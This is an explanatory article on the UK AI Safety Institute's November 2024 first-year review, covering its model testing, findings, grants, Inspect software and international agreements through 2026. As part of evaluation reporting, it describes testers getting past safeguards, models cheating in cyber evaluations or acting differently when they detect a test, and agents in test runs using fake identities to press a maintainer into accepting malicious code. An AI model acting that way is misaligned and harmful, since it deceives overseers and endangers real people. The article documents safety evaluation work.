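# The UK AI Safety Institute's review of its first year (November 2024)

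## What was the AI Safety Institute, and what did its review report?

The UK AI Safety Institute is a government research body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. The British government set it up in November 2023, and it has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. In mid-November 2024 its director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, published *Our First Year*, a short review of its first twelve months. They defined its mission as giving governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems". By "empirical" they meant based on measurement, and they argued that if people worry that AI models might help with cyber attacks, resist human control or manipulate whole populations, somebody should measure the risk.

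Ilott and Leung grouped the year's work into three areas. The institute had built sets of tests and run them on 16 models. It had worked with other governments and AI companies towards global standards, including levels of ability that no model should reach without precautions. It had also tried to draw outside researchers into safety work with funding, open calls and free software. Ilott and Leung ended by welcoming a government plan to put the institute on a statutory footing, so that its existence and powers would rest on an Act of Parliament instead of a minister's decision.

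The institute mainly tests frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. A frontier model of 2023 no longer counts as one because newer models are more capable. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, for example with making a chemical weapon. Evaluators look at abilities and safeguards separately because a model may have dangerous knowledge but refuse to share it, and a user who gets round the refusal can then obtain that knowledge. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation of a model before its developer releases it to the public, while there is still time to fix any problems.

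*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology policy paper that founded the institute, said it would not be a regulator. The institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Ilott and Leung repeated the point a year later, writing that the institute's tests are not "government safety certificates".

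The institute's mission had changed by the time of the review. In the founding paper, it was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden, unexpected advances in the technology. That aim was demanding, and outsiders could in principle check it by asking whether such advances had surprised the government. The review's aim of equipping governments with understanding is more modest. The three functions changed too. The department had asked for evaluations, foundational safety research, and the exchange of information between governments, companies and the public. In the review, information exchange has expanded into setting global standards, and the research function is mostly about getting others to do the research.

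### From Taskforce to institute

The institute began as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and entrepreneur, became its chair on 12 June, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. The government modelled the taskforce on its COVID-19 vaccine unit, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025).

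TIME reported that Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May 2023. After some talk about economic opportunity, he surprised them by asking why they had signed a statement comparing the risks of AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also got each of them to agree to let the new team examine their latest models before release. The institute's access to unreleased models originated in that voluntary agreement.

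Independence was part of the case for doing such work inside government. The team, which renamed itself the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, argued in its first progress report that without a neutral third party AI companies would be "marking their own homework" (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The founding paper also argued that tests that touch on national security require very sensitive knowledge, which only governments hold.

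The Taskforce was constitutionally an ordinary part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, though Hogarth liked to describe it as a start-up inside government. The department's top civil servant answered for its spending, and its ministers answered to Parliament. Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary.

The UK government hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that AI poses significant risks. They also agreed to an international report on the science of AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release.

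Sunak had announced the week before that a permanent institute would take over the Taskforce's work, and the department made the change that November. The research team became the core of the institute, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. Two other Taskforce jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and building up British AI capabilities, remained with the department's policy staff.

The department also promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. TIME put the institute's £100 million at around ten times the budget of its American counterpart. The comparison is rough because the founding paper treats the £100 million as an initial investment, not a yearly budget.

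### Four progress reports

Hogarth wrote that effective start-ups send regular updates to their investors, and he published four such updates for the public between September 2023 and May 2024. The review continued this series.

The first came on 7 September 2023, 11 weeks after the Taskforce began, and is almost entirely about people and partners. Hogarth announced an advisory board that included the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as well as Bengio and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He named outside groups that would help build tests, among them ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and spread. He also introduced Ilott, who had been running the Prime Minister's domestic private office and had earlier led the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team.

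By its second report, on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had 11 partner organisations and had helped to launch Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol on which its researchers would be able to run larger experiments. That month it mainly prepared ten-minute demonstrations for the summit, covering misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

In *AI Safety Institute: third progress report*, published on 5 February 2024, Hogarth (2024) counted more than 20 partners and announced that pre-deployment testing had begun. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) appeared in May, just before a second summit, in Seoul. It has one heading about building state capacity and another that reads "…and now we ship". Under the second, Hogarth listed the institute's first published test results, its free testing software and an international survey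 of AI risk. He also announced an office in San Francisco.

Within nine months, the reports shifted their focus from the resources the government was committing to the results it was getting, and the review continued that shift. Ilott and Leung wrote about models tested, tools released and agreements signed, and mentioned the staff only to thank them.

### Counting the researchers

The early reports focused mainly on hiring. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join and had three years of experience in the field. Hogarth wrote that the hardest challenge had been persuading leading researchers to work for the government, because pay in machine learning had risen sharply. The Taskforce could not match those salaries and had to attract researchers with its mission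 instead.

He used an unusual measure of progress, the research team's total years of frontier AI experience. By February 2024 he was calling it the institute's "core KPI", or key performance indicator. Headcounts appeared less regularly. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* reproduces a ministerial answer that gives one. The answer is undated, but the Taskforce's name suggests it is from the autumn of 2023.

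| Date | Researchers | Total years of frontier AI experience | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 | Frontier AI Taskforce, first report |
| September 2023 | no figure | over 50 | Frontier AI Taskforce, first report |
| Autumn 2023 | 14 | no figure | Parallel Parliament |
| October 2023 | no figure | 150 | Frontier AI Taskforce, second report |
| January–February 2024 | 23 | 168 | Hogarth, third report |
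| May 2024 | over 30 | no figure | AI Security Institute, fourth report |
| November 2024 | no figure | no figure | Ilott and Leung, the review |

Several of the recruits were prominent. Yarin Gal, who leads a machine learning group at Oxford, joined as research director in September 2023 and kept his university post. Leung arrived in October from OpenAI, where she had led work on the governance of highly advanced AI, and was chief technology officer by the following May. In February 2024 Hogarth announced two more research directors. Geoffrey Irving had led a safety team at Google DeepMind and is best known for "debate", a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other so that less capable supervisors can oversee them. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, joined to lead the work on AI's effects on society.

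Hogarth was clearly pleased with Irving's appointment. The previous July, a potential recruit had told him he might get some good people but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving".

The same report mentioned two departures. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who had helped to set up the Taskforce, returned to academic work and advocacy. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI, left the role of research director, which Hogarth had announced only in October. Hogarth wrote that she and the organisation would find other ways to collaborate, partly so that she could concentrate on other projects.

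Counting years of experience makes sense when the worry is that nobody in government understands the technology. It gives more weight to senior people, who were the hardest to hire, whereas a headcount would treat Irving and a new graduate as equals. But it has weaknesses as a measure of what the institute could do. None of the reports defines frontier experience or explains how to count a professor who keeps a university job. A team of 23 also gains 23 years of experience every year without hiring anyone. And the total doesn't show whether the experience is in the fields the tests need, such as biology or cyber security.

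In the second report, Hogarth wrote that the Taskforce had tripled its research team's capacity in seven weeks, citing the rise from 50 to 150 years of combined experience. That measure could mislead, because a few very senior recruits could produce the same rise without giving the team close to three times as many people to run tests. In February 2024 the average was about seven years per researcher, if the 168 years and the 23 researchers describe the same group.

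By then growth on this measure had slowed sharply, to 18 years between November and January. The fourth report, six months before the review, no longer included the measure, and Hogarth did not explain why. Plausibly, the institute no longer needed to prove itself by its staff list once it had test results to publish. But the public lost the only series of figures it could follow from the start.

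The missing headcount matters more because the institute had a target. In February 2024 Hogarth aimed for a team of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Ilott and Leung, writing about six weeks before then, did not mention the target, and neither the review nor the progress reports contain a figure that shows whether the institute met it. Growth up to May was a little slow for the target. The team went from 23 researchers to just over 30 in three and a half months, or about two a month, and at that rate it would have had roughly 45 by December. Reaching 50 would have taken closer to three a month. A growing organisation could manage that, so the institute may well have met its target.

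A House of Commons committee called the AI Safety Institute's team "impressive and growing" in a report of 28 May 2024, according to Research Professional News.

### Size, money and leadership in late 2026

The institute has since grown well past that target. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million per financial year, which over two years exceeds the Taskforce's entire initial investment. "Technical staff" may be a wider category than the "technical researchers" of 2024, but even allowing for that, the team is probably two or three times the size it was in May 2024.

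In July 2026 the institute also moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, when the government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology under the *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

Both signatories of the review have since left the posts they held when they signed it. Ilott took a more senior job in his old department in 2025, and Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, replaced him as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete followed in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). He had led the work on the Bletchley summit and on setting up the institute as Sunak's adviser on AI, as the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* notes.

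Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Of the three research directors of February 2024, only Summerfield is still on the institute's list of leaders, which now also includes Pawan Mudigonda, another recruit from Google DeepMind. Hogarth is still the chair.

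## How did the institute test AI models, and what did it find?

Ilott and Leung did not list the 16 models that the institute had tested, though they named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as companies that had worked with it. When the review appeared, the public could find scores for only five models, all under code names, in the institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI: May update* (2024). The count of five is slightly uncertain, because the institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) gives it as four. The institute had tested the safeguards of only four of the five, which may explain the difference.

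Within weeks, the institute and its American counterpart published two joint reports (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) that identified more of the models in the count. The report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives the UK institute's scores for that model, its predecessor and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The report on OpenAI's o1 adds o1 and o1-preview. Together with the five code-named models, these account for at most ten of the models in the count, because some of the o1 testing may have taken place after the review.

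TIME identified one more, Google's Gemini Ultra, which the institute tested before release without publishing anything. Two people who knew about the test said it found no significant new risks. At least five of the 16 models therefore remain unidentified, with no published scores. Ilott and Leung said the institute did not publish everything because results often contain sensitive material. The figure of 16 is plausible, but outsiders cannot verify it.

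### Access to the models

According to TIME, the companies had voluntarily promised Sunak only "early or priority access", and officials had to work out what that meant. They first asked for the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which would have let them run and alter it themselves. The companies regarded the weights as their most valuable property and refused, partly because other governments would then want the same. Officials dropped the request when they realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and they privately conceded that asking had been a mistake.

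Testing on a company's own computers also carried the risk that staff there would watch the tests and adjust the model to pass them. The companies agreed not to log the institute's tests or make individual testers identify themselves. The testers agreed not to enter classified material and instead used harmless stand-ins, such as questions about a virus that poses no danger. Geoffrey Irving, by then the institute's chief scientist, argued that a model able to give detailed advice on the harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

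By October 2024 the institute had a longer list of what good testing required. It wanted a "helpful only" version of each model, without the training that teaches it to refuse, alongside the version meant for the public. It also wanted to be able to switch safeguards off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on particular tasks. Without this access, a refusal could hide a dangerous ability. The institute also asked for technical discussions with the developer's own testers, their internal results, and enough time. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute wrote that it often still had no access to fine-tuning.

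### Methods

The institute used four main methods. In the quickest, software asks the model hundreds of questions, and a second AI model marks the answers using an expert-written guide. This covers many topics with little effort, but answering questions is not much like helping somebody carry out an attack, and the institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from these scores alone.

Agent tasks test what a model can do when acting on its own. Testers connect it to a "scaffold", software that lets it run commands, edit files and recover from errors. Many of the tasks are "capture the flag" puzzles like those in hacking competitions, in which the model has to find text hidden in a practice computer system. These puzzles are simple to mark because the model either finds the text or doesn't.

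In red teaming, experts probe the model themselves. They may take a specific crime and see which steps the model helps with, or start from an open-ended goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. This gives a more detailed picture but takes a lot of skilled labour, and the experts usually try each scenario only once.

Human uplift studies come closest to measuring the risk of misuse, which is whether a model helps people do harm they could not otherwise do. Researchers give one group the AI model and another group ordinary tools such as internet search, then compare how well each group does on a safe task that resembles a harmful one. These studies are too slow to run for every danger. The institute uses them partly to work out what score on a faster test should cause concern.

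All four methods can underestimate what a model can do, because a better prompt or scaffold may bring out abilities that the testers missed. The institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to find the most a well-motivated attacker could get out of a model.

### Three tiers of testing

The institute had little time to test models before their release, so it was piloting a tiered scheme in which worrying results in one tier of tests trigger the next.

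| Tier | Work | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests across many areas | 1–2 weeks, including checks and reporting | 1–2 weeks |
| 2, standard | Tailored prompts and new attacks, some expert red teaming | 1–2 weeks | 2–4 weeks |
| 3, elevated | Full expert red teaming, possibly human uplift studies | "several weeks" | about 5–10 weeks |

The last total is based on reading "several" as three to six weeks, since the institute gave no number. Developers were releasing models at about that pace or faster. The two joint reports date five 2024 releases by Anthropic and OpenAI: Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June, a new version of GPT-4o on 6 August, o1-preview on 12 September, the upgraded Claude on 22 October and o1 on 5 December. The gaps range from 37 to 47 days and average six weeks, so a full assessment of one model could easily still be under way when the next came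 out.

The scheme could still work, because Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute could run several testing exercises at once, and presumably few models would need all three tiers. The institute also saved time by writing its test plans and draft reports before it received a model. But it could finish a full assessment before release only if the developer handed over a nearly final model five to ten weeks early. The institute was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which resemble the final model and are available sooner, but it had not decided how similar they would need to be.

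### The May 2024 results

The five models in the May 2024 exercise were already in public use. The institute called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

To test hacking skills, the institute used 83 public puzzles for high-school students and 12 for university students. Each model had three tries at each puzzle. The best models solved more than half of the high-school set. On the university set, they sometimes worked out what a compiled program did but made no progress on the other kinds of problem. The institute also had experts write ten new puzzles, which could not have been in any model's training data. Scores on these were similar, so the models were probably not just repeating solutions they had seen.

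The models did much better at science. The institute asked them more than 600 unpublished questions in chemistry and biology. It also put some of the questions to people with PhDs or relevant work experience, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each. Most of the models did about as well as these experts, and one model, Purple, beat them at suggesting experimental approaches in advanced biology. When asked to write code for laboratory robots, however, some models invented functions that did not exist.

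An AI model marked these answers, so the result depends partly on how well it marked them. The institute compared it with human markers using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The automated grader's kappa was 0.52 with human graders, compared with 0.8 between humans. If, for example, two graders would agree on 40% of answers by chance, a kappa of 0.52 means they agree on about 71%, and 0.8 means about 88%.

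The grader was clearly less reliable than a second human would have been. It disagreed with humans mostly about which answers deserved partial credit, and it marked as correct fewer than 1% of the answers that humans had judged wrong. The finding that most models matched experts is therefore fairly safe. The finding that Yellow did worse is less certain, because it rests on Yellow giving more incomplete answers, which the grader was worst at judging. The institute said it had since improved the grader.

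In the agent tests, Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of software tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour. They completed none of the long tasks, which could take an expert four to 20 hours. On short tasks, models often failed through small slips, such as errors in their code. On long tasks, they made good plans but did not test their work properly or correct early mistakes.

The safeguards results were the most worrying. The institute asked four of the models harmful questions, first directly and then using simple attacks. Most models usually refused the direct questions, although Green answered up to 28% of one set. With the attacks, every model answered almost every question at least once in five tries. The attacks did not noticeably reduce the accuracy of answers to harmless questions on similar subjects, so the harmful answers were probably accurate too.

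### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The joint tests with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, are easier to interpret because the two institutes named the models. Each institute ran its own tests before release and shared its findings with the developer. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* came out four weeks after the model's release, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* came out 13 days after o1's.

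The British hacking suite had 47 challenges, 32 of them private. Experts rated each challenge by the skill needed to solve it. A "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer, has some technical background but little or no knowledge of security. An "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience in security. A model passed a challenge if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

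| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: hacking, non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |

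Many of these differences mean little. The Claude test had only 14 apprentice-level challenges, so Claude's lead of 36% to 29% is a difference of one challenge. The upgraded Claude scored 46% as a comparison model in the o1 report, ten points higher than a month earlier. The institutes did not explain the change, though the number of apprentice challenges had dropped to 13. (The o1 report's summary also gives o1 a score of 46%, apparently by mistake, since its results section and NIST both give 36%.) The clearest gain was o1's on the American hacking challenges, where it solved every challenge that any other model had solved and three more, all in cryptography.

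The British testers also checked how much help Claude would need with three hacking tasks that it had failed. It still failed all three after they gave it hints and, in one case, the right strategy and part of the code.

US AISI and UK AISI both got round Claude's safeguards, and reported that these would not reliably stop a determined person from getting answers to malicious questions. They published no safeguards results for o1. UK AISI also withheld its biology findings on both models, so the published biology scores are from US AISI. In most areas Claude did significantly worse than human experts on multiple-choice questions about practical research, but with specialist software it sometimes beat them.

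The o1 results probably understate the model's abilities. The version tested had trouble using tools and formatting its output, and the testers had to adapt their scaffold to help it recover from errors. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that a version better suited to tools might score higher, and UK AISI said it could not estimate the limit of o1's abilities in the time it had.

### Later results

Models have since far surpassed these scores. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 systems. The best models of 2025 completed apprentice-level hacking tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. These figures are averages over all attempts, so they are not comparable with the best-of-ten scores above. One model was the first to complete any expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years of experience.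 On software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, the success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025.

In chemistry and biology, models that had roughly matched experts in May 2024 now beat them by up to 60%. The institute also reported a human uplift study in which people without a scientific background wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure with viruses. Those using AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable version compared with those using only the internet. The 95% range was wide, from 2.8 to 7.9, but even the low end is a large effect.

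Safeguards improved too, though unevenly. The institute timed how long an expert needed to get round the protections against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The older system took ten minutes and the newer one more than seven hours. The institute still broke the safeguards of every system it had tested. It found almost no link between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, and concluded that protection depends mostly on how much work a company puts into safeguards.

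In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks a model could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat that trend. Both almost always completed the longest tasks in the test suite, which would take an expert eight to 12 hours, so the suite could no longer measure their limits.

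The institute therefore built harder tests, in which a model has to attack a whole simulated network. On 1 December 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run. This network had stronger defences than earlier ones, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The institute had asked for this kind of access in 2024.

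The institute has also continued its joint work with the American government's testers, and in July 2026 they published a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to the institute's summary, the assessment showed that this Chinese model trailed the leading American ones. The same month, the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score may partly reflect shortcuts.

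More capable models have also made testing riskier. In July 2026, according to the institute's *Incident Report*, AI agents acted against real people and organisations over the internet in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent used fake identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The institute found no resulting real-world harm. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls before resuming most testing around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

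### Why the institute does not certify models

A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a model's failure on the test is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, since the testers may have missed it. Irving told TIME that the science was not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks". He thought greater confidence would take far more resources, and that some of the necessary experiments could be done only inside the companies, given the institute's level of access.

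For the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, and the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. They also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models had deliberately underperformed. They found none, but in a few cases a model detected that it was being tested and behaved differently.

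The institute also did not measure everything that a safety certificate would have to cover. In both joint reports, the two institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model was safe or fit for release. They had tested a few kinds of ability in a pre-release version, and risk also depends on who uses a model and what other protections exist.

Models can change after a test, too. In spring 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview and then received a newer version. The newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts at a simulated attack that no model had completed before.

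## What did its research funding, software and international agreements produce?

Ilott and Leung described the institute's work on outside research and international standards as well as its testing. The research work is easier to check, because people can download software and apply for grants, whereas it is much harder to show that signing an agreement changed what a government did.

### Inspect

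The institute wrote Inspect to run its own evaluations and released it free of charge in May 2024. Inspect includes code that sends each question to the model, lets the model use tools, keeps a conversation going over several turns and marks the answers, which testers would otherwise have to write themselves. Testers choose a model and supply the tasks and marking rules, and the software runs the test and produces a score. They can run the same test on another model and compare the two. The licence allows anyone to change the code, and Hogarth hoped that others would "adapt and build upon" it, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024).

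In November, Ilott and Leung wrote that other governments and some leading AI developers were using Inspect, though they named none. The same day, the institute's JJ Allaire wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that the software had more than 50 contributors, including other safety institutes, leading AI companies and safety research groups. People rarely spend time improving a tool they don't need, so these contributions are fairly good evidence that Inspect was in real use.

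Allaire was announcing the dozens of ready-made tests that the institute released with the review, covering subjects such as coding, mathematics, cyber security and safeguards. The institute had developed them with two research organisations, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Allaire said that organisations had each been writing their own versions of the same tests, which wasted effort and meant that nobody checked anyone else's work. Tests of agents, such as SWE-Bench, in which a model tries to fix real faults in software, had been especially slow to set up. With the new collection, a tester could run SWE-Bench on any model with a single command.

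The collection has since grown to more than 200 tests, according to the copy of Inspect's documentation on the software security site Socket. A London nonprofit now maintains it and accepts new code only from people it has approved in advance, according to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*. In 2024, Allaire had invited everyone to contribute.

The institute has also released several companions to Inspect, including software for running agents in a sealed-off environment and for experiments on controlling AI systems that may be working against their users. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, called these the most widely used government-backed evaluation tools in the world. He gave no user numbers, and there are probably few other government-backed tools of this kind. In June 2026 the institute also published a guide to its working methods. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing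 AISI’s Engineering Playbook* confirmed that the institute still uses Inspect for many of its own tests of frontier models.

### The bounty and the open call

The institute had launched its bounty for new evaluations eight days before the review, so it had no results to report. The institute wanted tests of what models can do on their own, such as copying themselves across the internet, and better scaffolds for running agents. Applicants first submitted a design. The institute gave those who passed this stage £2,000 for computing costs and expected to pay £3,000 to £15,000 for a finished test, at £100 to £200 per hour.

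The institute received more interest than it expected and extended the first deadline by two weeks. Successful applicants had until March 2025 to finish. The institute's blog has a post about the launch but none about winners, so it is unclear how many usable tests the money paid for.

Ilott and Leung also mentioned a recent open call for people to work with the institute on safeguards, the science of evaluation and safety cases. The institute later published work on all three subjects, but its summaries of that work do not mention the call.

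### Grants

The review's statement that "we're funding research into the systemic risks associated with AI" was slightly premature, because applications were open until 26 November. Systemic risks come from the way society uses AI, for example in hospitals, banks and power grids. The UK government had promised £8.5 million for this research, including £4 million in the first phase, according to its *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*.

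The institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, announced the first 20 projects in *Strengthening AI resilience* in April 2025, after receiving more than 300 applications. One project, at the University of Nottingham, was to develop ways to investigate AI accidents and learn from them. Another, at the Alan Turing Institute, was to study how AI-generated disinformation during security incidents might lead to public disorder.

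Two larger programmes followed.

| Programme | Launched | Money | Size of each grant | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI safety | October 2024 | £4 million (first phase) | up to £200,000 | 20 |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | £50,000–£200,000 | no figure |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27 million, including partners' money | £50,000–£1 million | 60 |

The Challenge Fund was for unsolved problems in AI safety and security, such as misuse and attacks on AI systems. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* gives the fund's total value, and the AI Security Institute's *Grants* gives the size of the awards.

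The Alignment Project pays for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, the AI Security Institute reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (February 2026). One grant went to economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Another went to LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio is on the project's advisory board, but expert reviewers and a separate board assessed the full proposals.

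Much of the money comes from outside the institute. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also funders. This lets the institute support far more research than it could alone, but it also means that companies whose models it tests help pay for its largest grant programme.

In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* said a second round was "due to open this summer". The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that the institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expects to offer other academic grants.

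The three programmes total about £36 million. The AI Security Institute's website gives a lower figure of over £15 million, which matches the Alignment Project's size at its launch and may be out of date. Ilott and Leung had hoped to bring about "orders of magnitude more research by others". The increase from £4 million to £36 million is ninefold, just under one order of magnitude. Money is only a rough measure, and the alignment projects are still too new to judge by their results.

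### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The institute said in August 2024 that it would sketch such arguments for AI models more advanced than any that existed at the time. On 14 November, the day after the review, it published a template for an "inability" argument, in which a developer shows that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, in this case hacking.

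To make an argument of this kind, a developer has to work out which abilities an attacker would need, test for them, and show that the model fails even when testers have done their best to help it succeed. The most capable models no longer fail such tests for hacking, as the institute's 2026 results show. Their developers would have to argue instead that safeguards stop attackers from using the ability. The institute published an example of that argument too, in May 2025, but it cannot require any company to make either kind.

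### Testing alongside the Americans

On 1 April 2024, the UK and US governments signed a memorandum of understanding that set out their intentions. The main one was for their institutes to develop an "interoperable programme of work". According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), this meant sharing an approach to testing methods and infrastructure, doing joint research and exchanging information. The institutes would also "explore" exchanging staff. The most concrete plan was to carry out at least one joint test of a publicly available model.

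The UK and US institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. Ilott and Leung wrote of "several joint testing exercises", but the only joint reports published that year are on those two models. In practice, "interoperable" meant that each institute ran its own tests, and the o1 report that NIST (2024) published has separate sections for the American methods and results. Two different sets of tests are more likely to catch something that one would miss, but their scores are hard to combine.

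In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "censorship and regulations" had too long been justified in the name of national security. The centre kept the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with companies. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), its new duties included assessing the AI systems of America's adversaries and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

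Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the centre as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name. Paulo Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. The testing work carried on, which fits MacKenzie's view, but the centre's international role is closer to Carvao's description. British and American testers still work together, but their joint assessment in July 2026 was of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which is consistent with CAISI's new interest in foreign systems.

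### Canada and San Francisco

The UK and Canada announced a partnership on 20 May 2024, before Canada had given details of its own institute. According to the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, they planned to exchange staff, share computing power, do joint research on systemic risks and work towards a fuller memorandum. The clearest sign of cooperation since then is that the Canadian institute helped fund the Alignment Project from its launch, though it might have done so without the partnership. The UK institute signed similar agreements with Australia and Germany in 2026.

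The institute announced its San Francisco office on the same day as the Canadian partnership, hoping to recruit local talent and work more closely with the Americans. It planned to open the office that summer with a small technical team under a research director, according to TechRadar's *UK AI Safety Institute to open new US office*. Ilott and Leung did not mention the office in the review, and the institute's current description of itself does not mention it either, so it is unclear what became of the plan.

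### The scientific report

The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI gave governments a survey of existing research that they could use directly. It covers what AI can do, what risks it poses, how well people can reduce those risks, and where scientists disagree. Bengio chairs the report, and the institute, as its secretariat, organises the work. Hogarth wrote that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which does a similar job for climate science, had inspired the report.

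Thirty countries, the EU and the UN took part in the international report on AI safety. When the review came out, only the interim version, from May 2024, had been published, and Ilott and Leung promised the final one before the Paris summit in early 2025. It appeared that January, as promised, and later editions have followed. It is difficult to say how much the report has influenced any government's decisions.

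### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korea hosted the second AI summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024 (UK government, *AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. Each company writes its own safety policy, and the institute was preparing a conference where the companies could compare their policies. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute was still setting out which technical practices it thought AI developers most urgently needed.

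In a separate commitment, twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed that frontier models should not have certain abilities without suitable precautions. They mentioned help with chemical and biological weapons and the ability to escape human oversight. Ilott and Leung called these limits "red lines" and said the institute was working with others to "flesh out specific thresholds".

Setting a threshold is harder than agreeing that a model should not help people make biological weapons. Governments would have to choose a test, decide what result is too dangerous, and specify what a developer must do when a model reaches that result.

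### The network of institutes

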